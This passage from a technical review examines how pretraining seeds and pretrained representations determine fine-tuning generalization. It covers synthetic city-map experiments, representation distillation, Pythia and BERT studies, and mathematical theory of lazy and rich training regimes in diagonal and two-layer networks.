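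They then pretrained every model for another 50,000 steps (after the original 2 million) on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, and trained the classifiers again in the same way. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, while accuracy stayed close to 63%. The classifiers' training labels hadn't changed, so they can't explain the drop. Pretraining from scratch on the swapped text lowered the correlation to 0.19, which was not reliably lower than 0.26. BERT stayed frozen while the classifier heads were trained, and full fine-tuning could weaken or strengthen the effect.

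The 25 original models had the same pretraining text and differed only in their seeds. Their accuracies were all close to 62.6%, but their bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part of this range to the pretraining seed and some of it to randomness in training the classifiers.

### 278 models that differ only in their seeds

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, examined the effect of the seed in an artificial world where they know what a good representation should look like. The world, which comes from Park (2026), *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, consists of several thousand cities at their real locations. The cities appear in the text only as codes such as p_6400. The pretraining text consists of seven kinds of geometric statement, including statements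 about distances (such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728"), angles, perimeters and whether two line segments cross.

The text never gives the coordinates of these cities, but all the statements about them are consistent with a single map. Park found that such a map forms in networks' internal activations. In the run he describes in detail, the map formed during roughly the first 15% of training, then stayed nearly fixed while the network's accuracy kept improving.

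Yang and Park's fine-tuning task uses a relation that never occurs in pretraining. Given four cities, the model must state the signed angle between the line from city 1 to city 2 and the line from city 3 to city 4, and an answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. In each training example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mix the two groups. A model could therefore solve the training examples with either two unconnected maps or one map of the whole world, but only the whole-world map gives the right answers on mixed questions.

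Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, each with six layers, and fine-tuned them all on this task. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Accuracy on the mixed questions, taken at each model's best point during fine-tuning, ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. A model counts as generalizing only if it scores above 0.205, and 216 of the 278 did not. Only 15 reached 0.30, which Yang and Park call the good runs.

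Neither measure a developer would normally check identified the good runs. The typical model scored 0.89 on new questions of the kind it was trained on, but many models with similar scores failed on mixed questions. Lower pretraining loss went with somewhat better generalization (a correlation of −0.41), but only 2 of the 15 good runs were among the tenth of models with the lowest loss. When the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with almost the same loss, scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

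A seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data, and neither seems decisive alone. Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained models with all 90 new combinations of one seed's starting weights and another's data order. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. It is also surprising that the models differed so widely after fine-tuning, because they had all trained on seven kinds of statement, and in Park's earlier work training on several kinds made the maps of different models more alike.

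### Giving the model the correct map

Yang and Park gave some models the cities' true coordinates to test whether the internal map causes the differences. They used a learned linear function to turn each city's two coordinates into a vector, then added that vector to the model's activations at the city's code in every layer after the first. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

The gain came from the geometry in the added vectors, not from their marking each city as a distinct object. In a control, the researchers shuffled the coordinates so that every city had a consistent vector but the wrong location. These models still learned the training task, with an accuracy of 0.87 on questions within a group, but scored 0.17 on mixed questions, the same as models with no coordinates.

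This experiment used slightly different pretraining tasks and settings, so its scores can be compared only with one another. The coordinates were also present during fine-tuning and testing, and accuracy fell to chance or below when the researchers removed them at test time. The result shows that a correct map is enough for good generalization when a model always has access to it. It doesn't show that ordinary pretraining could produce such an accurate map, and none of the 278 models came near 0.90.

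### Copying a representation from one model to another

A stronger test uses only maps that models had learned for themselves. Yang and Park took one of their three best models as a teacher and trained a poor model, the recipient, to reproduce the teacher's activations after the fifth of its six layers. This is representation distillation. For an input $x$, with $h_5$ for those activations and $\theta$ for a model's weights, the training adds the term

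$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \rVert^2.$$

The researchers first trained the recipient with this term on ordinary pretraining text, which contains no examples of the new task, and then fine-tuned it on the angle task with the term still active. For comparison, they also distilled the teacher's behaviour by training the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities (each token here is a single character). The table gives accuracy on mixed questions for two poor models and a third model whose pretraining text never related the Americas to the rest of the world.

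| Treatment | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model with unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Teacher's behaviour distilled | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Teacher's representation distilled | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Behaviour distillation raised models A and B's agreement with the teacher on the most likely next token from 81% to 83–84%. So a model can nearly match a good model's outputs on pretraining text and still lack what it needs for the new task. Giving behaviour distillation five times the weight raised the scores only to about 0.11 and 0.10.

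The improvement also depended on what happened during fine-tuning. When the researchers copied the representation first and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, model A reached 0.20 before falling back to 0.13, and model B reached only 0.10. Most of the benefit disappeared unless the training kept pulling the recipient towards the teacher. Pulling a poor model towards its own pretrained activations left it below the 0.205 threshold, so the pull alone can't explain the result. But the experiment changes both the representation and the fine-tuning, and the gain was small when only the representation changed.

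Yang and Park repeated the distillation with 274 teachers and one poor recipient. The recipient did better when the teacher generalized well under a modified kind of fine-tuning that limits changes to the representation (a correlation of 0.70). In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, however, the recipients' gains correlated slightly negatively (−0.21) with the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning. What a teacher passes on is therefore somewhat different from what makes a model score well after ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning partly reshapes the representation, so the scores also reflect how much of the original representation survives.

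### Cities that pretraining never connected

Yang and Park tested whether fine-tuning can make up for missing pretraining. They pretrained some models, including the one with unrelated groups in the table, on text in which no statement connected a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models formed a separate map for each group, and none of the 30 fine-tuning runs scored above 0.20 on mixed questions.

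The researchers then fine-tuned such models on all seven original kinds of statement, including the missing information that connected the two groups, before testing them on the angle task. The two maps became less sharply separated but didn't merge. None of 25 runs passed the 0.205 threshold, though representation distillation had raised the same kind of model to 0.32.

This is some of the best evidence for the strong thesis, since the later data contained the relevant relations and the models still did not come to use a joint map. But it comes from tiny models and one training recipe. All 25 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. A much longer second stage, or one closer to pretraining in scale, might have merged the maps.

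### Limiting how far the representation can move

Models with poor maps still learned the training examples under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park suspected that these models fit the examples by reshaping their representations. In support of this, the more a model's weights changed during fine-tuning, the worse it tended to generalize (a correlation of −0.40).

Yang and Park therefore fine-tuned all 278 models again, penalizing each model for moving away from its own recent layer-5 activations. They call this representation regularization, and it is the modified fine-tuning they used to score the teachers. Accuracy on questions within a group, which had been high for nearly all models, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. It also correlated more strongly with accuracy on mixed questions (0.67 instead of 0.51). A model that can't learn the task under the penalty probably lacks a suitable representation,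 so a developer could treat failure to learn it as a warning sign without any out-of-distribution test data.

The penalty didn't turn poor models into good ones. Of four models that had scored low after ordinary fine-tuning, one from the top group and one near the threshold rose to between 0.30 and 0.40 with the penalty, while two poor models stayed near chance. The top model had evidently started with a useful map and lost part of it, since full fine-tuning can damage pretrained features. Too strong a penalty lowered the scores of good models.

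### The same intervention in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the distillation in Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on ordinary text. The 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter versions each come in ten copies that differ only in their seeds. The researchers invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on text stating which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. The text also included questions and answers about which country 240 of the people live in. The researchers tested the models on the countries of the other 160, which a model can work out only by combining two facts.

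After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten copies scored between 0.21 and 0.32 at the smaller size and between 0.30 and 0.54 at the larger. The researchers fine-tuned each copy only once, so these ranges include some variation from the fine-tuning itself. At 160 million parameters, they took the worst copy and distilled a strong copy's representation into it at layer 10 of 12. Accuracy was 0.403, compared with 0.256 when they regularized the worst copy towards its own original activations at that layer and 0.222 with ordinary fine-tuning. At layer 2, distillation did no better than regularization.

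The experiments at 410 million parameters used two weak recipients and two teachers. Distillation at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one recipient's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other's from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. In 22 of the 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and strength, every distilled run beat every control run. At layer 16 the teacher added little, and in an earlier trial, stronger distillation at shallower layers gave no benefit over the control.

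These results make it unlikely that the distillation effect is specific to the city world. They are weaker evidence that the seed matters in the same way in language models, because one of the teachers at 410 million parameters, chosen for its score with regularization, scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range for the ten copies. Both model sizes are also very small by current standards, and nobody has shown that seeds matter this much in models hundreds of times larger.

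### Predicting the outcome before fine-tuning

Yang and Park tried several summaries of the map's geometry, and none had a correlation stronger than 0.16 with the score after ordinary fine-tuning. The summaries included how accurately a linear function could recover the cities' coordinates and how many dimensions the representation effectively used. If the pretrained representation largely determines the outcome, some measurement of it should predict which models will generalize.

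The best predictor was a linear probe trained to extract the answer to an angle question from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Of the 27 models with the highest probe scores, 7 were good runs, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The other 8 of the 15 good runs had lower scores. The probe score's correlation with generalization was 0.32 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.64 with regularization.

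Mehri and Schütze's probes, by contrast, correlated with generalization at around 0.9. Their probes compared different relations within one model, and some relations are far easier to read from a model than others. Yang and Park's probe had to rank near-identical models on a single task, which is probably much harder and is the problem a developer faces when choosing between pretraining runs. The interventions show that the representation matters, but Yang and Park say they don't yet know which property of it is responsible.

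### When the fine-tuning seed matters

McCoy and colleagues found what seems to be evidence against this. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI from the same pretrained weights, and accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 4% to 76%. In these examples, the model must recognize that "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" does not imply "The doctors saw the manager". On ordinary MNLI examples, any two of the models gave the same label 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches.

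Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for those solutions in the weights of the same 100 models. They took two fine-tuned models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and measured the loss of the models on the straight line between them, with weights

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

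Two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions, if the loss stays low all along the line between them. If the loss rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. The models fell into two clusters with barriers between them. The larger cluster tended to use sentence structure, while the 12 models in the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. Average accuracy on pairs that break the overlap shortcut was 30% in the larger cluster and 10% in the smaller, although average MNLI accuracy differed by only half a point.

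More training does not seem to move a run out of the wrong basin once it has entered. On a second task, judging whether two questions are duplicates, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better cluster late in training, but those well inside the worse cluster moved further into it. Pretraining therefore appears to leave a few basins that fine-tuning can reach, and the fine-tuning seed affects which one a run enters.

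However, the basins explain only about 30% of the variance in accuracy on overlap pairs, judging by the averages and spreads that Juneja and colleagues report. Most of the variation is between models in the larger cluster. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) suggests a closer link when it describes sorting the models by basin as essentially equivalent to sorting them by this accuracy.

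Yang and Park measured the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed in the city world. They fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. The two models from the good group always scored above 0.31, and the two poor ones never scored above 0.10. The three borderline models varied much more, and one ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance among these seven models, which they had chosen to span the full range of scores. In a random sample of 43 models with ten fine-tuning runs each, it accounted for 74%.

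One way to reconcile these findings is to see BERT as borderline on subject-object swaps. It encodes who did what to whom, but that information helps little on MNLI, so small differences between runs could change the result. But all 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on passives that break the overlap shortcut, which looks more like Yang and Park's consistently poor models. This explanation fits the numbers, but no experiment has tested it directly.

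The BERT runs also varied the output head, which was randomly initialised each time, whereas Yang and Park's models kept their pretrained output layer. Juneja and colleagues found that training the head first, with the rest of the network frozen, greatly reduced the separation between clusters but changed accuracy on the overlap pairs only slightly. The random head therefore probably contributes to the separation. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for much longer. It handled the overlap pairs significantly better and formed no clear clusters, as one would expect if more pretraining had made the grammatical rule easier to learn during fine-tuning.

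McCoy and colleagues predicted that BERT's results would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated. Sellam and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this, in which separately pretrained copies of one architecture differed substantially on several stress tests. Fine-tuning each of the 25 MultiBERTs many times on MNLI and testing every run on HANS would show how much of the variation in a real language task comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

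## Mathematical models of how pretrained weights favour some features

Copying a representation from one model to another changes how the second model generalises, but Yang and Park could not identify which property of the representation was responsible. In a simple enough network, researchers can calculate exactly which of many possible solutions training will reach and how that solution depends on the pretrained weights.

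### How a starting point becomes a preference

The simplest model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that two features both equal 1 in every training example and that every label is also 1. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit these data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both weights by the same amount at each step because the two features always have the same value, so the difference between the weights stays the same throughout training. If the weights start at 0.5 and 0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they both start at zero, they both end at 0.5.

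The same holds for any number of features. Let $\theta_S$ be the weights after pretraining and $\theta_T$ the correct weights for the new task. Let $P_\parallel$ pick out the directions that the fine-tuning examples cover and $P_\perp$ the directions that they leave open. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, start from a known result about where training ends:

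$$\theta_{\text{final}} = P_\perp\,\theta_S + P_\parallel\,\theta_T.$$

The fine-tuned model is correct in the directions that the fine-tuning data constrain and keeps its pretrained weights in the rest. Its error on new inputs therefore depends on how far the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks differ in the unconstrained directions, and on how much new inputs vary along them. Pretraining can transfer well even between tasks with very different weights, provided that the weights differ mainly in directions the data constrain.

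Shachaf and her co-authors turned this into a measure of task similarity and tested it on handwritten digits. They trained a model to tell one pair of digits apart, such as 2 and 3, then fine-tuned it on another pair, such as 5 and 6. Across 20 such combinations with 15 fine-tuning examples, the $R^2$ between their measure and the model's accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the plain distance between the two sets of weights. With 30 examples, the gap narrowed, with $R^2$ values of 0.69 and 0.62.

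Shachaf and colleagues also analyse linear networks with several layers. As the number of layers grows without limit, only the direction of the pretrained weights matters, not their overall size. A very deep network can then learn a rescaled version of its old task from a single example, which a one-layer model can't do. If the first layer stays frozen, however, the fine-tuned network can only compute a multiple of the pretrained function, whatever the new labels are. This is an extreme case of the strong thesis, but it depends on pretraining from almost zero weights on a single task, which leaves the first layer with only one usable direction. They suggest that larger initial weights or several pretraining tasks might avoid the failure.

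### Lazy and rich training

In a one-layer model, pretraining sets the initial weights but can't make one feature quicker to learn than another. A diagonal linear network adds this possibility with a second layer. Each feature $d$ passes through its own first-layer weight $w_d$, which sets how strongly the network represents it, and its own output weight $v_d$, which sets how much the answer depends on it. The feature's overall coefficient is the product, $\beta_d = w_d v_d$. (The full version has separate positive and negative pathways for each feature, so that its coefficient can easily take either sign.)

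If $g_d$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $\beta_d$ increases, gradient descent with very small steps changes $w_d$ at the rate $v_d g_d$ and $v_d$ at the rate $w_d g_d$. The coefficient therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\beta_d}{dt} = (w_d^2 + v_d^2)\,g_d.$$

A feature that the network already represents strongly has a large $w_d$, so its coefficient grows faster for the same error. $w_d$ is a simple version of extractability, and pretraining can change it in this model.

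How much the features then change depends on the size of the weights. Large weights need to change only slightly to fit the data, so the learning speeds stay almost constant and the features are effectively fixed. This is called the lazy regime. Small weights have to grow many times over, and the learning speed of each feature increases as it grows, so the most useful features outgrow the rest. This is the rich regime, in which the network learns its features.

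Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved that when all features start with equal weights, the size of those weights affects which solution the model learns. Among all the solutions that fit the data, very large initial weights (the lazy regime) lead to the one with the smallest sum of squares, $\sum_d \beta_d^2$. Very small ones (the rich regime) lead to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\sum_d |\beta_d|$, which favours sparse solutions that use few features. For example, suppose that a second feature always has 0.8 times the value of the first, so that the coefficients must satisfy $b_1 + 0.8\,b_2 = 1$. The lazy solution uses both features, with coefficients of about 0.61 and 0.49, while the rich one uses only the first.

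If only $r$ of $d$ features are relevant, the rich solution, which is sparse, needs on the order of $r \log d$ examples, whereas the lazy one needs on the order of $d$. However, Woodworth and colleagues found that the initial weights may have to be exponentially small to come close to the rich limit, so real training probably often falls between the two regimes.

Besides the size of the weights, training depends on the balance between layers and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) showed that an imbalance between the two layers can push a diagonal network towards lazy training. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), diagonal networks that started from pretrained features stayed lazy at small learning rates, while large learning rates pushed them towards the rich regime, where they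 lost pretrained features that the new task didn't need.

It is less clear which regime describes the fine-tuning of large language models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, is in the lazy regime. The paper bases this hypothesis on observations of training and doesn't prove it.

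### The penalty that pretraining leaves behind

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues derive the inductive bias of a diagonal network that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. They first pretrain the network on one task until it makes no errors. They then set all the output weights to a constant $\gamma$ and balance the positive and negative pathways, so that the network outputs zero for every input at the start of fine-tuning. Pretraining can therefore influence fine-tuning only through the first-layer weights, which are the network's representation.

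Two further quantities describe the weights before pretraining. The absolute scale $c$ is their overall size. The relative scale $\lambda$ runs from −1, when the second layer is much larger than the first, to 1, when the first is much larger. If $\hat\beta_d$ is the coefficient that pretraining gave feature $d$, then fine-tuning ends at the solution that minimises a total penalty among all those that fit the new data:

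$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)\quad\text{subject to fitting every fine-tuning example,}$$

$$q_k(z) = \tfrac14\sqrt{k}\,\bigl(u\,\text{arcsinh}\,u + 1 - \sqrt{u^2+1}\bigr)\quad\text{with } u = 2z/\sqrt{k},$$

$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

This penalty describes where gradient descent ends up, even though the training objective doesn't include it. The quantity $\sqrt{k_d}$ grows with the strength of feature $d$ after pretraining. While the new coefficient $\beta_d$ is small compared with $\sqrt{k_d}$, the penalty is close to $\beta_d^2/(2\sqrt{k_d})$, so a coefficient of a given size incurs a smaller penalty when the pretrained feature is stronger. Once the coefficient is much larger than $\sqrt{k_d}$, the penalty grows almost in proportion to the coefficient's magnitude, which favours sparse solutions.

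Different settings of $c$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ produce four regimes.

| Regime in fine-tuning | Penalty | How the network gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\sum_d \lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | First layer relatively tiny before pretraining, output weights reset to zero |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $\sum_d \beta_d^2/\lvert\hat\beta_d\rvert$ | Tiny initial weights, first layer larger than the second |
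| Lazy, independent of pretraining | $\sum_d \beta_d^2$ | Very large initial weights, or very large output weights after the reset |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the others | Intermediate settings, especially of the relative scale |

In the third regime, a network can learn its pretraining task perfectly and still gain nothing from it in fine-tuning, so successful pretraining doesn't guarantee that its features will guide later learning.

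Two measures locate a network among these regimes. The $\ell$-order is the percentage by which a feature's penalty rises when its new coefficient rises by 1%. It is 1 when the penalty favours sparse solutions most strongly and 2 when it has no such preference. Pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the feature's *pretrained* coefficient rises by 1%. It is −1 when doubling a feature's pretrained strength halves its cost, and 0 when pretrained strength makes no difference. Anguita and colleagues proved that

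$$1 \;\le\; \ell\text{-order} + \text{pretraining dependence} \;\le\; 2.$$

A network therefore can't have both the strongest preference for reusing pretrained features and the strongest preference for sparse solutions. If its pretraining dependence is −1, its $\ell$-order must be 2, so it reuses old features without seeking a sparse solution, and if its $\ell$-order is 1, its pretraining dependence must be 0. The values below come from the formulas for a feature whose new coefficient equals its pretrained one, with tiny initial weights and output weights reset to zero.

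| Relative scale $\lambda$ | $\ell$-order | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 |
| 0 | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| −0.9 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| −0.99 | 1.23 | −0.23 |

The best point on this scale depends on how the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks relate. In simulations, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime needed the fewest examples when both tasks used the same features. The rich, pretraining-independent regime did best when the tasks shared no features, and the intermediate regime did best when the fine-tuning task used a small subset of the pretraining features. Anguita and colleagues also predicted the error curves with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and the simulations matched the predictions.

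### Two features that always occur together

The weighted penalty of the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime is simple enough to apply by hand to the problem that fine-tuning data often leave open. Suppose that pretraining gave a spurious feature a strength of 4 and the target feature a strength of 1. Every fine-tuning example with label 1 has both features, and every example with label 0 has neither. Training then solves

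$$\min\;\frac{b_1^2}{4}+\frac{b_2^2}{1}\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_1+b_2=1.$$

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one feature to the other must leave the total unchanged, so the two slopes, $b_1/2$ and $2b_2$, are equal. That makes $b_1$ four times $b_2$, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, in proportion to pretrained strength. The model outputs 0.8 for an input with only the spurious feature and 0.2 for one with only the target feature. If it answers "yes" whenever its output exceeds 0.5, it follows the spurious feature every time, even though it gives the target some weight.

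This split doesn't depend on lazy training. With tiny initial weights and output weights reset to zero, the full penalty gives the same 0.8 and 0.2 at any relative scale above −1, because features that always occur together receive weight in proportion to $\sqrt{k_d}$. But a large new head weakens the preference. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma^2 = 10$, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

If the training set also includes one example that has only the spurious feature and the label 0, an exact fit requires $b_1 = 0$ and therefore $b_2 = 1$, however strongly pretraining favoured the spurious feature. One such example among a million has the same effect as half a million of them. The calculation explains why pretrained strength decides between features that the labels can't separate, but it doesn't reproduce the graded need for counter-evidence in real networks.

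One way to recover that need is to drop the exact fit. Suppose that a share $r$ of the examples has only the spurious feature and label 0, that the rest have both features and label 1, and that training minimises the average squared error plus $\mu$ times the same penalty. The solution then satisfies

$$\frac{b_1}{b_2} = \frac{1}{\tfrac14 + r/\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, the spurious feature's share of the total weight falls from 80% with no counter-evidence to 74% at a counter-evidence rate of 0.1%, 44% at 1% and 9% at 10%. The two weights are equal at a rate of 0.75%, which would rise to 9.75% if the target's pretrained strength were 0.1 instead of 1. The weak thesis predicts this relation, but $\mu$ is arbitrary and these results don't establish that real networks need counter-evidence for this reason. Real networks may also fit rare exceptions by memorising them, which a model with only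 two features can't do.

The result also depends on discarding the network's old predictions before fine-tuning. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, kept the old predictions and studied the limit in which the two layers have equal weights. The main part of the penalty then depends on which features pretraining used and whether their coefficients were positive or negative:

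$$\sum_{\text{new features}} |\beta_j| \;+\; \sum_{\text{inherited features}} \bigl(|\beta_i| - \text{sign}(\hat\beta_i)\,\beta_i\bigr).$$

The penalty on an inherited feature is zero if its coefficient keeps its sign and $2|\beta_i|$ if the sign reverses. If both features in the worked example have positive pretrained coefficients, any division of the weight between them has no penalty, and their strengths affect only a smaller correction. If pretraining used only the spurious feature, all the weight goes to it. The penalty also favours irrelevant inherited features as much as relevant ones.

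The first version arguably resembles fine-tuning BERT with a new head, and the second resembles fine-tuning a language model that keeps its output layer. If so, the simple rule that a feature's weight increases with its pretrained strength may be less accurate for current language models than for the older sentence classifiers.

### Selecting from inherited features

A new task often needs only a few of the features that pretraining supplied. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2024) used the term "nested feature selection" for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime, in which networks are biased toward reusing inherited features and toward using few of them. They had earlier derived the penalty for networks with infinitesimal initial weights, where $\ell$-order and pretraining dependence always sum to 1.

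The diagonal networks had 1,000 input features. Pretraining used 40 of them, and the fine-tuning task used some or all of those 40. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't need substantially fewer examples when the new task used fewer features, because the penalty on strong inherited features is almost quadratic and so barely favours solutions that use fewer of them. Networks whose weights were multiplied by a factor below 1 before fine-tuning learned the sparser tasks from fewer examples and still favoured inherited features over new ones.

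Head-only training gives exactly the weighted penalty from the worked example. It did about as well as full fine-tuning when both tasks used the same 40 features. When 10 or 20 of the new task's features had not been used in pretraining, full fine-tuning did better because it could select a sparse set of new features as well as reuse old ones. Full fine-tuning may not do better in other settings, because updating every weight can also damage the pretrained features.

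Lippl and Lindsey also studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. These networks selected from inherited features without rescaling. They could also benefit from a pretrained feature that was only similar to the one they needed, by rotating it slightly during fine-tuning. For this part of the theory, Lippl and Lindsey assumed that training changes the weights as little as possible, which only approximates what gradient descent does.

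Both groups tested their predictions on ResNet-18, pretraining it on 98 classes from a 100-class collection of small photographs and fine-tuning it to distinguish the other two. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. Anguita and colleagues got better generalisation when they started pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers, and worse when they enlarged all the initial weights. A smaller head after pretraining helped when the number of examples was intermediate.

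As nested feature selection predicts, the network's last layer used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and most of them came from pretraining. Small early layers still helped when Anguita and colleagues changed the optimiser, used a 60/40 split of the classes, or fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers.

They also pretrained a small transformer on addition and multiplication with remainders, and fine-tuned it on related arithmetic with nine different divisors. Starting with smaller embedding weights, which turn each input symbol into a vector, generally reduced the error. Divisors that shared no prime factor with those in pretraining were noticeably harder. The transformer had only one hidden layer, so these results are weak evidence about large language models.

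The image experiments also have limits. The ranking of different weight scales wasn't always consistent, though the differences were not statistically significant. Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, already showed signs of nested feature selection in Lippl and Lindsey's tests, and rescaling their weights in either direction reduced performance. The theory can't yet predict which regime a given design starts in. The experiments support the claim that the scale of the weights affects how fine-tuning uses pretrained features. But neither group controlled which features the two tasks shared or made two features compete to predict the same label, so the experiments don't test whether pretrained strength decides which one the fine-tuned model uses.

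### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

*Features are fate* (2024), a theoretical study of transfer between tasks, argues that a pretrained model's features determine how well it can adapt to new tasks. A strict reading would be that fine-tuning can only select from what pretraining provided, but the mathematics doesn't support this. Even in a diagonal network, a feature that pretraining ignored is only more expensive. Declèves and colleagues showed that, without label noise, fine-tuning recovers the correct solution from a number of examples on the order of

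$$s + f + m\log d,$$

where $s$ features matter for the new task, $f$ inherited features are irrelevant, and $m$ relevant features are either missing or have the wrong sign. Each missing feature adds a factor of $\log d$ to the cost, since the data have to identify it among all $d$ inputs.

In a diagonal network, every possible feature is already a separate input, so the network never has to construct one. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a harder case, in which each feature is an unknown direction in $d$-dimensional space. The target function is a sum of $m+1$ ReLU units. The pretrained network has already learned $m$ of them exactly, while the last unit starts with a tiny weight and a random direction. In general, the network can't fit the labels without the missing feature.

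Their method updates the output layer much faster than the hidden layer. In the limit, the output weights adjust immediately to whatever the hidden units currently compute. A hidden unit then changes direction at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the tiny unit turns far faster than the pretrained ones. At first, the old features' output weights partly compensate for the missing feature. As the new unit turns towards the right direction, those weights return to their correct values, while the old features hardly change.

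This takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, regardless of how many features the network already had. Learning all $m+1$ features from scratch takes at least on the order of $m \times d$ examples. Pretraining therefore helps the network learn a feature that was absent from its representation, because only one direction remains to be learned from the data.

The guarantee requires orthogonal features and $d$ at least on the order of $m^2$. With fewer dimensions, the new unit may start in a region from which training leads to a wrong solution. The proof also covers only one missing feature and assumes that pretraining recovered the others perfectly.

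Experiments suggest that the result doesn't depend on all these assumptions. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 20 pretrained features in 500 dimensions on 4,000 examples, and the features were not exactly at right angles. Training the two layers at different speeds recovered the missing feature, as did penalizing movement of the hidden weights away from their pretrained values. Head-only training couldn't represent the missing feature and stopped improving. Full fine-tuning fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new inputs because it slightly altered the old features, which were still about 99.7% similar in direction to the originals.

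A later experiment started from a pretrained network of 100 hidden units instead of the idealised starting point. The new task combined 10 of the 20 old features with one new one. The network needed 8,000 examples and longer training, but with the two successful methods it again learned the new feature with little change to the old ones.

This is a counterexample to any general claim that fine-tuning only reuses features. It doesn't contradict the weak thesis, because no easier feature in these experiments predicts the labels equally well.

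## How full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, full fine-tuning damaged the pretrained features, which made the network do worse on new inputs. This can happen even when pretraining has supplied every feature the task needs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved this for a two-layer linear network and found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Compared with head-only training, which leaves the representation unchanged, full fine-tuning usually did better on inputs like the training data and worse on very different ones.

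### Why the features change unevenly

The network turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, $Bx$, and a head $v$ combines these into one output, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$. The correct output is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Pretraining supplies a matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. The head starts at zero or at random, as when a developer adds a new classifier to a pretrained model. The training inputs cover only some of the $d$ directions, so many combinations of $v$ and $B$ fit the training data perfectly.

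With squared error as the loss $L$, the gradient for the feature matrix is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,v\,x_i^\top.$$

Every term in the update to $B$ contains a training input $x_i$. If a new input $u$ is at right angles to every training input, each $x_i^\top u$ is zero, so no update changes the features $Bu$. The features of the training inputs do change, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

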